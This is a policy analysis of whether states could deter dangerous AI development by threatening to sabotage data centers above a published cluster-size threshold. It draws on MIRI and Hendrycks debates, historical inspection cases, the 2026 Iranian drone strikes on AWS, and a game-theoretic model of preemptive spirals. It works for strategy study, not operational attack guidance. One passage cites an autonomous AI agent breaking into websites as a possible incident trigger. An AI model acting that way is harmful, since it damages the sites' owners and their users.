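### The argument over access

A state that fears sabotage has reason to keep a rival's inspectors out. Hendrycks and his coauthors believe the threat of attack can overcome this reluctance because it "gives states the leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals," so that no state has to rely on espionage alone. They compare the result to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show they were not hiding missile deployments.

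MIRI objects that using threats to obtain inspections is circular. A threat works only if the state making it can tell when its rival has done what the threat forbids. If that requires inspections, the threat cannot be used to obtain them. MIRI thinks the only way around this would be to threaten things with no clear link to dangerous AI, including harmless AI projects and assets that have nothing to do with AI. It describes such threats as apparently unprecedented and expects states to resist them as blackmail.

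Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection only indirectly. They argue that deterrence can begin with spying and sabotage, which each state can do alone, and later develop into international verification. States will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and the risk of sabotage is such a reason.

This reply resolves the circularity in principle. Espionage only has to be good enough to worry a rival, and a worried rival may prefer inspection to sabotage. The reply is less convincing for the owner of a harmless campus, who gains from an inspection only if a clean result will end the threat. That owner may also fear inspection because visitors who learn how a site is cooled and powered also learn how to disable it. Refusal is therefore weak evidence of guilt. If 90% of dangerous projects and half of innocent owners refused, a refusal would raise the probability that a project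 is dangerous from 4% to only 7%.

A size threshold also avoids this circularity, because a foreign state can estimate a cluster's size without permission. But enforcing one comes close to the kind of threat MIRI describes. Most of the campuses under threat would have no clear link to dangerous AI, and their owners would have to give up some privacy to be safe.

### Two suspicions that inspectors tested

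In the summer of 1993, the United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, of carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Both chemicals can be used to make chemical weapons. China denied the charge, and the ship waited at sea for weeks because it could not enter its planned ports in the Gulf. China eventually agreed to an inspection at Dammam in Saudi Arabia, where Saudi and Chinese representatives searched the cargo with American experts present. In early September, the representatives reported that neither chemical was aboard. The United States accepted the finding but did not apologize.

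This inspection was possible because the accusation was about particular chemicals on a particular ship, a third country was willing to host the search, and China had a strong interest in getting the ship moving and clearing its own name. The search could also settle the matter, because inspectors only had to check whether the chemicals were in the containers.

Kumchang-ri, in North Korea, was a harder case. In 1998, American officials suspected that a large underground site was meant to house a secret nuclear reactor or a plant to extract plutonium, which would have violated a 1994 agreement between the two countries. After months of negotiation, North Korea agreed in March 1999 to let Americans visit the site more than once. The United States offered an agricultural project and supplied food aid during the same period, but denied that it was paying for access.

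The American team that visited in May 1999 found a large, unfinished complex of empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site had no reactor or plutonium plant, finished or under construction, and was poorly suited to either. But the department said the site could house such a facility after substantial modification. A second team visited in May 2000 and found no sign of change.

Both cases partly support Hendrycks and Khoja, since the United States acted on its own intelligence first and obtained access afterward. However, it gained that access through diplomatic pressure and bargaining, not through a declared threat to destroy the ship or the tunnels. The cases also show that a government can be wrong about a specific accusation even when it has much more evidence than the size of a building.

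A data center resembles Kumchang-ri more than the *Yinhe*, because the worry is partly about what the owner might do there later. It is also much easier to convert than the tunnels at Kumchang-ri, which would have needed major construction to become a nuclear plant. OpenAI moved much of its Astra models' computing capacity to other work within a week. An inspection that found nothing wrong at a data center could therefore be out of date within days, unless the host allowed inspectors or sensors to stay.

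## Checking whether the threat would be believed

Until inspectors or sensors can stay at a site, a size threshold has to work by deterrence alone, and a threat deters a rival only if the rival believes it. MIRI's seven conditions for deterrence can be used to test whether a rival would. In late November 2026, six American sites were above an example threshold of 500,000 H100e per site, and no known Chinese site was. A Chinese threat against American sites would therefore begin with six violations, while an American threat against Chinese sites would begin with no known violations.

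### The seven conditions at 500,000 H100e

| MIRI's condition | A line at intelligence recursion | A line at 500,000 H100e at one site |
|---|---|---|
| The rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the line | Met, but very late | Not met: a project can spread over smaller sites |
| The deterrer can monitor the line | Barely, from outside | Roughly |
| The deterrer can state the line clearly | Only in words open to dispute | Yes, once it defines the unit and the site boundary |
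| The deterrer has the means | Doubtful: sabotage may only cause delay | Few targets, but the work can move |
| The deterrer has the will | Plausible, if it fears for its survival | Weak while the flagged sites are commercial |
| The harm outweighs the gain | Doubtful, if the prize is dominance | Easier, because complying costs less |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain | Uncertain: firms build, but governments receive the threat |

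A trigger based on cluster size does best on monitoring and clarity, since the number of chips in a building doesn't change when a model's abilities do. MIRI gives several reasons why a trigger based on what an AI can do would be hard to monitor. Models improve broadly, so one built to be good at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Even developers cannot predict, for example, how well their next model will find software vulnerabilities. A finished model can also gain abilities later, through further training or through software that lets it plan and use tools.

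A line based on ability also invites what MIRI calls salami slicing, in which a rival approaches the forbidden act in steps too small to justify a response. The same problem can arise with a threshold of 500,000 H100e, even though a site is either above it or not. Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over artificial superintelligence (ASI), that a country could add computing power gradually and never give its rival a clear moment to act. A site that grew from 450,000 to 550,000 H100e would stay within ordinary measurement error the whole way.

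Cluster size fails the first condition most clearly. Nobody has shown that a recursion needs 500,000 H100e in one place, and a developer with better algorithms or several linked campuses could stay below the limit.

A high threshold makes the threat easier to carry out because it shortens the list of targets. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, was an early critique of MAIM. Restating its argument later, Mazarr writes that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A limit of 500,000 H100e reduces the list of American targets to six. But if China disabled all six, 27 other American sites above 100,000 H100e would remain. Five of them have at least 250,000 each, so the 27 together have at least 3.4 million, more than twice the capacity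 of Colossus 2. China could therefore carry out its threat in full and still not stop the project.

Sabotage may not even disable the six. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program but probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. Developers can restart a failed training run from a saved copy. MIRI also cites tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis. The United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects in these exercises, which slowed the projects without halting them. MIRI admits that the sample is small.

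The threat seems to give a state more reason to comply with a size limit than with a general ban. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND commentary's objection that a state that halts its AI program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Complying with a limit on the size of one site means giving up much less. A company could build two campuses of 300,000 H100e instead of one of 600,000. At Epoch AI's average cost and with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, a 500,000-H100e site costs about $16 billion, so splitting it might well be cheaper than losing it. But complying is cheap only because the same computing can continue elsewhere.

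The last condition raises the question of who is supposed to respond. Delaney notes that many independent private companies make the important decisions about American AI, so Washington would have to restrain them because of a foreign threat. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect that opponents could portray negotiating on those terms as giving in to blackmail. MIRI adds that a government may let its firms continue because it fears that interfering would make it lose the race.

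### Six crossings and no response

Suppose China had announced the 500,000 limit in January 2026. Amazon's New Carlisle campus passed it in March, and five more sites had passed it by late November. Unless the companies had held back, Beijing would have had six occasions in about eight months to carry out its threat or let it lapse. Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action, and that Washington might mistake a serious one for a bluff. A published number would make the problem worse, because anyone with satellite pictures could date each crossing and see that China had not acted.

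China could answer that it had looked at New Carlisle and found an ordinary business. That would be a good reason not to attack, and it might even make a threat against recursion more believable, since it would show that Beijing could tell recursion from ordinary commercial use. But American companies would learn that passing 500,000 H100e does not by itself bring a response. Ignoring six such crossings would discredit the size threshold, though other threats might still be believed. For example, a government that had ignored six commercial campuses might still attack a seventh if it had a stolen document describing a recursion there.

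*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there may always be someone the message has not reached. A cluster-size threshold is easier to communicate than a doctrine, but it will not deter a company whose managers think that no state would attack a data center in peacetime.

### Demanding that a site shrink

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguished deterrence from compellence, which means using a threat to make someone act, and thought compellence was usually harder. A state that deters can announce its line and wait for its opponent to move, but a state that compels has to set a deadline, or the opponent can keep promising to comply later. A compelled opponent must also give way in public, whereas a deterred one can claim that it never meant to act. The compelled opponent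 will also want to know that one concession won't bring a second demand, which the state making the threat can seldom prove in advance.

A Chinese threat with a limit of 500,000 H100e would face each of these problems. The owners of six sites would have to remove or switch off chips by a deadline because a foreign government had told them to, with their customers and shareholders watching. They would also have to trust that Beijing would not lower the limit the following year as algorithms improved.

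Even honest compliance would be hard to see, because the cooling equipment would stay on the roof after the chips were removed. Stopped fans could mean that the chips were gone or that they had little work that week. An owner could also move half the chips to another building 15 kilometers away. That building would probably count as a separate campus under Epoch AI's rule of thumb, though a fast link might let the two halves keep working together.

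China could exempt existing sites and threaten only new ones. The threat would then be deterrence again in form, but the exemption would protect Colossus 2, which has almost three times the limit. Sites already under construction would also be difficult to handle. If China demanded that Meta stop building Hyperion, its partly built Louisiana campus, the company would have to abandon a project on which it has already spent money.

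The United States could announce a threat against China with a limit of 500,000 H100e before any known Chinese site crossed it, since Ulanqab, the largest known Chinese campus, should still be below that size at the end of 2027. But six American sites already exceed the limit. Unless the United States also applied it to itself, Chinese leaders could reasonably take it as a demand to stay behind.

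### Whether a firm can stay within the limit

A large technology company can serve its customers without crossing a threshold of 500,000 H100e per site, because it can answer their requests from many smaller campuses. Google already has 12 sites above 100,000 H100e. The company would pay for more land, substations and permits, and would find it harder to train its largest models, but it could stay in business.

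The assurance is weaker than this suggests, because the company also has to look compliant. Even if analysts knew exactly which chips it held, a site of 400,000 H100e would have about a one-in-five chance of a reading above the limit, the same as an 800-megawatt site under a one-gigawatt limit. A cautious owner would have to keep the site much smaller. At a limit of 100,000 H100e, companies would have to break up dozens of existing sites to serve customers within the rule, and the claim that they cannot comply would be close to true. A limit on each company's total computing power would be harsher, since a company could not avoid it by splitting its campuses.

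Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would rely on transparency to spare everyday services. Mazarr's proposed assurance is much broader. He would have the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress at all, though he concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. Still, his promise would cover a company that built a very large site for ordinary reasons and would be left exposed by a size threshold.

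### The price of carrying out the threat

The three largest American campuses whose power is known, Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene and New Carlisle, have about 3.1 gigawatts of IT power in total. At $38 billion per gigawatt, they would cost roughly $118 billion to build. An attack would also hurt tenants such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and a tenant may be based in a different country from the campus. A strike on Stargate UAE, for example, would damage both an Emirati campus and an American company's business.

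Delaney argues that because AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, a rival may treat an attack on it as a bigger escalation than the attacker intended. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to weigh that possibility before sabotaging an American site, and its leaders might prefer to risk American dominance than nuclear retaliation. A threat of sabotage is not very believable if the other side can deter it in this way.

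Wildeford and Delaney's most important objection for a size threshold is that governments currently see training AI as legitimate and firing missiles at data centers as unacceptable. For MAIM to work, they argue, states would have to come to see frontier training, or building large data centers, as an act of war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise calls the destruction of data centers a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations, and notes that even past sabotage typically took place in wartime.

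The objection is much stronger against a size trigger than against a recursion trigger. A government with proof of recursion could at least tell its allies and its own public that the rival was doing something new and dangerous. If the trigger were only cluster size, the government would have to explain why it had attacked a data center like dozens of others, perhaps including some of its own.

The RAND commentary predicted that such a policy would be unstable as well as hard to believe. The passage Mazarr quotes describes rivals studying each other's AI work with an intensity "verging on paranoia" because neither could know when the critical moment had come. A published cluster-size threshold would give them a definite moment, but one with little connection to the danger. Both Mazarr and his former coauthor prefer to make the United States harder to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger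 and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient without restricting the pace of progress. Mazarr's version includes hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would also leave less for anyone enforcing a size threshold to detect.

None of these critics has shown that a frightened state would do nothing. Delaney estimates that if China expected American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, there is about a 60% chance it would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks of some kind. This is a personal estimate, and it depends on a fear that the size of a campus alone would not create.

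### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The Iranian strikes of March 2026 show that states sometimes attack commercial data centers. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) confirmed drones "directly struck" two of its sites in the UAE. The company described structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE cloud region went offline, and cites Uptime Institute's judgment that this was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* counts roughly 60 disrupted services.

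AWS attributed the damage at the third site, in Bahrain, to a nearby drone strike, while *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense institute RUSI, attributes it to debris from a nearby strike. Bahrain is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate targeting than the two direct hits, though according to a Tom's Hardware headline, Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's cloud.

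These attacks weaken any claim that commercial ownership protects a data center. They also show that a state will accept harm to bystanders, such as the customers of banks and payment services. But Iran was already at war when it attacked. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes the attacks as part of a barrage of drones and missiles that followed American and Israeli strikes, which had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before. A state that has already suffered such an attack has much less to lose by hitting a data center than China or the United States would have in peacetime.

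These reports give no evidence that Iran chose the sites for their number of AI chips or wanted to slow anyone's AI development. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* suggests that one possible motive was the American military's use of AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Claude. The targets were also in Gulf states without nuclear weapons. The strikes are therefore little evidence of whether China would attack a data center campus in Texas for growing too large, or whether the United States would attack one in Inner Mongolia for the same reason.

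The March strikes probably made Iran's later threat against Stargate UAE more believable. Iran also set a condition that the United States could meet without closing any data centers, which was to spare Iran's power and desalination plants. An owner whose cluster had already crossed a size threshold could not comply so easily.

### Ambiguity and the defense of deterrence

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but argue that norms follow strategic realities. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They expect states to find it easier to justify sabotage, both to their own citizens and to other countries, as security officials come to understand the danger. They reject the charge by RAND critics that the threat is "unilateral and coercive," arguing that the bid for total dominance is the coercive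 act and that sabotage would be self-defense.

They argue that deterrence means shaping a rival's perception of risk, and that an exact threshold is only one way to do it. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. People also obey laws that use terms such as "reasonable", which courts leave partly undefined. Delaney adds a military example. Russia does not know exactly which actions by its aircraft would lead a NATO country to shoot one down, and it is probably more cautious as a result.

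Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to sabotage a rival for reaching "AGI" would be too vague to guide anyone. They would still start with an ambiguous line and let governments clarify it through continuing talks. If the talks failed, a government could use minor sabotage to signal that its rival had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja also think the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money protecting its project or choose less dangerous methods.

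This is a good answer to the claim that deterrence needs a precise number. It also partly solves the problem of ignored crossings, since a state that never published a limit breaks no promise when it leaves a large commercial site alone. But if uncertainty about nuclear retaliation keeps states from attacking American infrastructure, as in the power grid example, it should also discourage them from sabotaging American data centers, as Wildeford and Delaney argue. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. A state could therefore hope to avoid retaliation by acting secretly, but the victim might then mistake the damage for an accident and learn nothing about the limit.

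The successful examples of ambiguity involve lines that people with innocent aims have little reason to cross. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to attack a power grid, and a Russian pilot can easily stay out of NATO airspace, so uncertainty about the exact line mainly worries those considering misbehaving. Large data centers have ordinary commercial uses, so an unstated limit on cluster size would cover Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and their tenants. If none of them knew whether the limit was 100,000 or 1 million H100e, the most cautious firm might slow down while the one most determined to build superintelligence went ahead.

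Courts that interpret "reasonable" hear both sides before they punish anyone, but a company under an ambiguous threat would get no hearing. Ambiguity about what counts as a recursion is easier to tolerate, because a business can run a chatbot without letting AI systems design their successors unsupervised. However, most frontier AI companies plan to automate their research, so some large firms would still be unsure whether the threat applied to them.

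## Checking whether the threat would make conflict more likely

A government that takes a rival's threat seriously has to consider whether the rival might attack one of its harmless sites by mistake. At a limit of 100,000 H100e, China could make that mistake at any of 33 known American sites, and the United States could make it at one known Chinese site. If a government thinks such a mistake is likely enough, it may prefer to disrupt the rival's data centers first, even if it believes they are all harmless.

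### A two-state example

Suppose two states can each either wait or disrupt the other's data centers first, and each knows that the other's routine sites exceed the threshold. The table shows one state's losses, in arbitrary units.

| | The rival waits | The rival disrupts |
|---|---|---|
| The state waits | 0 | 10 |
| The state disrupts | 4 | 6 |

A state that attacks a rival that had no plan to attack loses 4 units through retaliation and lost trade. A state that waits and suffers a broad attack loses 10. If both attack, each loses 6, assuming that damage to the rival's projects at least keeps the rival from pulling ahead.

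Let *r* be the chance, in the state's own estimate, that the rival will attack. Waiting then has an expected cost of 10*r*. Disrupting first has an expected cost of 4(1 − *r*) + 6*r*, or 4 + 2*r*. The two are equal when *r* is 50%, and above that waiting stops being the better choice. For other costs, the break-even point is

*r* = *c* ÷ (*c* + *h* − *b*)

where *c* is the cost of attacking a rival that waits, *h* is the cost of waiting and being hit, and *b* is the cost when both attack. If covert sabotage reduced *c* from 4 to 1, the break-even point would fall to 20%. If attacking saved a state only one unit when the rival attacked too, so that *b* was 9, it would rise to 80%.

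Unlike the rule for a single state facing a suspicious site, this calculation doesn't depend on whether the rival's sites are dangerous, because fear of being attacked is enough to make conflict more likely.

Each flagged routine site gives a rival another chance to mistake it for a dangerous project and launch a broad attack. The next table shows the chance of at least one such attack in a year, assuming that each site has the same independent chance of provoking one.

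| Flagged routine sites | 1% chance per site | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (China, above 100,000 H100e) | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 6 (United States, above 500,000) | 6% | 11% | 26% |
| 11 (United States, above 250,000) | 10% | 20% | 43% |
| 33 (United States, above 100,000) | 28% | 49% | 82% |

With the original costs, mistakes alone make it better to disrupt first in only one case, when there are 33 sites and each has a 5% chance of a mistake. Even this may overstate the danger, because a mistaken attack might damage just one campus. If that damage cost 3 units, waiting would be better even if the attack were certain, since disrupting first costs at least 4. A government can tolerate occasional sabotage of a single site, but it has much more reason to act if it sees the first sabotage as the start of a campaign.

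### The spiral toward striking first

Fear can add to the risk from mistakes. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers, describes a "preemptive spiral" in which each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, and so concludes that "we must attack them first, especially if we suspect they're close." Each side knows the other is reasoning the same way, which adds to the pressure to strike first.

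The two-state example can show when this happens. Neither government knows the other's break-even point. Suppose each thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Suppose also that both countries have 33 flagged sites, with a 1% chance of a mistake at each.

1. Each state starts with a 28% chance of being attacked by mistake.
2. Each realizes that the other faces the same 28%, and that there is a 14% chance this is already above the other's break-even point. Adding that possibility raises the risk of attack to 38%.
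3. Each then realizes that the other has also reached 38%, which raises the risk to 50%. Further rounds bring it to 64%, 81% and finally certainty.

Nobody in this example has built anything dangerous or made an actual mistake. The governments attack because each expects the other to.

With the numbers known in late November 2026, the spiral doesn't start. The United States again faces a 28% risk from mistakes, but China, with one flagged site, faces only 1%. The chance that the United States attacks first out of fear raises China's risk to about 15%. That is below the lowest possible break-even point, so China has no reason to attack out of fear, and the American estimate stays at 28%. The spiral would run to the end if the chance of a mistake at each site were 2% instead of 1%, or if it stayed at 1% and China had eight or more flagged sites.

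The exact numbers depend on invented costs and the assumed range of 20% to 80%. More generally, commercial growth can make a stable situation unstable even if neither country's intentions change.

Arnold's spiral also requires that attacking first give some protection, which is doubtful for data centers. A nuclear first strike may destroy the missiles the other side would use to retaliate, but disabling a campus in Inner Mongolia would not stop Chinese hackers from disabling one in Texas. If attacking first gave no protection, *b* would equal *h*, the break-even point would be 100%, and there would be no spiral. The benefit of attacking first would have to come from slowing a rival that might otherwise gain a lasting lead, so the pressure to attack should be greatest when both sides think a recursion is near.

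Spying on flagged sites could also start a conflict. Arnold points out that botched spy missions almost led to dangerous escalation during the Cold War, and that watching a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets. A threshold that flags dozens of ordinary companies gives intelligence agencies a reason to break into all of them. A company that discovered such a break-in could not know whether the intruder had come to inspect, steal or sabotage its work.

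### How owners would adapt

Data center owners would change their plans once a foreign government published a limit on cluster size. Most of the possible changes would make the threshold less useful, and some would make the owners' own sites look more suspicious.

| Adaptation | Effect on how routine sites look | Effect on finding dangerous projects |
|---|---|---|
| Staying just below the limit | More suspicious if it looks like evasion | Harder, because a dangerous project can do the same |
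| Splitting work across linked sites | More suspicious, because of new high-speed links | Much harder |
| Building in third countries | More suspicious if the tenant is unknown | Harder, and a response involves another government |
| Concealing | Much more suspicious | Much harder |
| Fortifying | Much more suspicious | Sometimes easier, if only dangerous projects do it |

Companies that stayed just below the limit would be the hardest to tell apart from violators. With the measurement error Epoch AI reports, a site built at 90% of the limit would have about a one-in-three chance of being measured as over it. Twenty such sites would produce about seven false positives.

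Splitting a large cluster also works against MAIM, which depends on projects being large, concentrated and easy to disrupt. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests states that value mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their computing power centralized even if the technology no longer requires it. A size threshold gives companies a reason to disperse theirs.

Building abroad has become harder for Chinese firms. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a US rule, announced on November 16, 2026, that requires licenses to ship advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* adds that the restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers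 rent. An American hyperscaler could still move a large cluster to Malaysia to stay below a Chinese limit on American sites, while a Chinese competitor would have more reason to build at home. That would add flagged sites in China, and the two-state example suggests that growth there is more destabilizing.

Concealment weakens the evidence most. In the earlier calculation, a second sign such as unusual secrecy raised the chance that a flagged site was dangerous from 4% to 25%. If the threat led half the owners of routine sites to hide them, the same sign would raise the chance to only 6%. Companies could become secretive simply by ending disclosures that now help analysts, such as chip counts in investor filings.

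Governments might even encourage operators to hide harmless sites. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any attack, hardens its AI projects and makes them difficult for a rival to understand. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm coordination. Under a size threshold, this strategy would include hiding harmless sites along with sensitive ones.

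*Superintelligence Strategy* treats fortification as the most important adaptation to MAIM to prevent, and compares it with missile defense in the Cold War. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's missiles. The paper proposes similar understandings against hardening data centers, and warns that even rumors of hardening could cause fear. A company would accept such an understanding more easily if the threat clearly did not apply to its site. A company whose commercial campus is above a published threshold has an ordinary reason to protect it, and giving up that protection would mean trusting the rival not to attack.

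### Whether to build in remote places

*Superintelligence Strategy* advises building large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. This would make a physical attack less dangerous to civilians, because a missile that misses a campus in open country is much less likely to hit homes.

But an attack that kills fewer people is easier for a government to order. If remote siting halved the loss from attacking a rival that waits, from 4 units to 2, the break-even point in the two-state example would fall from 50% to 33%. Remote siting saves lives overall only if it reduces the harm of each attack by more than it increases the number of attacks, and nobody has the data to calculate whether it would.

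Putting data centers in remote areas would do little against cyberattacks, which are lower on the escalation ladder and therefore more likely. It also would not protect a hospital or bank hundreds of miles away that relied on a data center's computers. Missile silos are different because no civilian service depends on them. Building new campuses in remote areas to protect their neighbors is reasonable, and many are already built there for cheap land and power, but their location should not make anyone more willing to treat them as targets.

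### The strike on al-Shifa

On August 20, 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. Thirteen days earlier, al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. The CIA said a soil sample taken near the plant contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX, and American officials linked the plant to Osama bin Laden.

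At a Pentagon briefing that day, an intelligence official said that the plant was unusual because Sudanese soldiers guarded it, and that he had seen no commercial products from it. People who had worked there denied that it was heavily guarded. The plant was a major supplier of medicine in Sudan, and the United Nations had approved a contract for it to send veterinary medicine to Iraq.

*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), the official American inquiry into the September 11 attacks, gives some of the reasoning behind the decision to strike the plant. Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, asked what the government would say if it spared the plant and terrorists later released nerve gas in the New York subway. He considered wrongly sparing the plant much worse than wrongly striking it. The commission reports that President Clinton and his senior advisers still defended their judgment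 years later, but that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

Michael Barletta, a scholar of weapons proliferation, reviewed the public evidence in a 1998 Nonproliferation Review article, *Chemical Weapons in the Sudan*. He thought a small amount of the chemical might once have been at or near the plant, but concluded that the plant probably had no role in developing chemical weapons.

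The victims had little chance to correct the record. Sudan asked the UN Security Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed the request. The plant's owner, Salah Idris, sued after the US government froze his assets, and it released them in 1999. In 2010, a federal appeals court dismissed a later suit over the strike itself, holding that judges could not review the decision to attack.

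American officials acted on evidence much more specific than the size of a building, and most of what has emerged since suggests they were wrong. The case also shows how ordinary features of a site, such as guards, can seem to confirm a suspicion officials already hold.

The al-Shifa case is less useful for judging the risk of a spiral, because Sudan could not do comparable harm to the United States and had no realistic option of attacking first. The United States and China can badly damage each other's data centers, and both have nuclear weapons. That should make either government more careful than Washington was in 1998, but it also makes a mistake much more dangerous. The al-Shifa strike also followed a deadly attack. A data center that crossed a size threshold in peacetime would create less public pressure for an immediate response, unless officials also believed that a recursion was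 about to begin.

### Whether the race is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM, for the danger of mistaken attacks. They add that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its models. They think graduated responses, talks and mutual visibility would turn this disorder into more stable deterrence.

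One way to test the argument is to imagine the same race without a published size threshold. The United States could still mistake a stockpile of chips for preparation to dominate, and China could still panic over a rumored breakthrough. They could still spiral toward a first strike, because that requires only fear and some advantage in going first. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the race causes these dangers.

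Other errors would disappear if there were no published limit on cluster size. Nobody would attack a site to prove that the limit was serious, and companies would have no reason to keep their sites just below it or split a cluster to avoid it. The threshold causes these errors, so they can't be excused by blaming the race. This is less of a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja's own proposal, which needs no size limit.

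Their remedies would help with threshold errors to different degrees. A graduated response limits the damage from the first mistake. But it works by giving a rival the chance to back down at each step, and a company running a chatbot has no bid for dominance to give up. It can only shrink or close a legitimate site. If it does neither, the deterrer must escalate against a harmless target or stop and look as if it had been bluffing.

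*Superintelligence Strategy* says each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, so that neither misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. That is hard to achieve when the sabotage is secret, because a government that discovers unexplained failures at one campus may not know whether the cause is a limited warning, the first step of a larger operation, or faulty equipment.

The paper also mentions joint off-switches, which would let several states disable a project together. If both governments had to consent, one frightened government could not shut down a harmless site alone. That would prevent many false positives, but a country bidding for dominance would be unlikely to agree to disable its own project.

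Talks are more useful, because a government could explain a large commercial campus before it crossed the limit, or the two sides could agree to raise the limit. It would help most if each side could see what the other's chips were doing, but a published limit makes this harder because it gives owners a reason to hide their clusters.

### The US-China incident channel

The US and China have started to set up a way to communicate about AI emergencies. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, and that the proposal did not include chip export controls. On September 25, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to create a communication channel for incidents and hold a regular dialogue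 on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report from September 28, noted that the White House had given no starting date for the US-China channel for AI incidents, and that nobody had defined which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share.

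Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal with AI systems that get out of control or cause serious harm. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger might be an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

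Since then, public reports have mostly described further preparation. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives November 27 as the date for the next round of the dialogue. None of these reports describes a message sent through the channel.

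Bessent also said that the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. If both sides kept to it, the agreement would rule out one of Arnold's worries, a sabotage plan that starts automatically when a sensor reports a violation. But Bessent spoke of "major" military operations, and a government might decide that covert sabotage of one data center was not major.

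The channel could reduce errors from a size threshold if the governments used it for more than accidents. Beijing could tell Washington in advance that a new campus at Ulanqab would serve commercial customers, or ask whether a sudden failure there was an attack. Neither government has said the channel would cover data center construction. Washington would also have reason to doubt an explanation it could not check, and a government that had secretly sabotaged the campus would probably deny it.

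## Choosing among trigger designs

Most of the problems with a size threshold arise when a government both publishes a number and threatens force against any site above it. The government could set the number so high that no company reaches it, or so low that it would make sense only inside a treaty with inspectors. It could keep a moderate number but question the operators of sites above it instead of threatening them. Or it could base the threat on what the chips are doing and use size only to decide where to look.

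### A limit above every commercial site

A very high limit is attractive because it would leave ordinary business alone while still catching the most conspicuous kind of bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes such a bid, an American "Manhattan Project" in which Washington uses the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to send AI chips to a single desert compound. Under such a limit, no company would have to shrink a site, and the assurance would be easy to believe.

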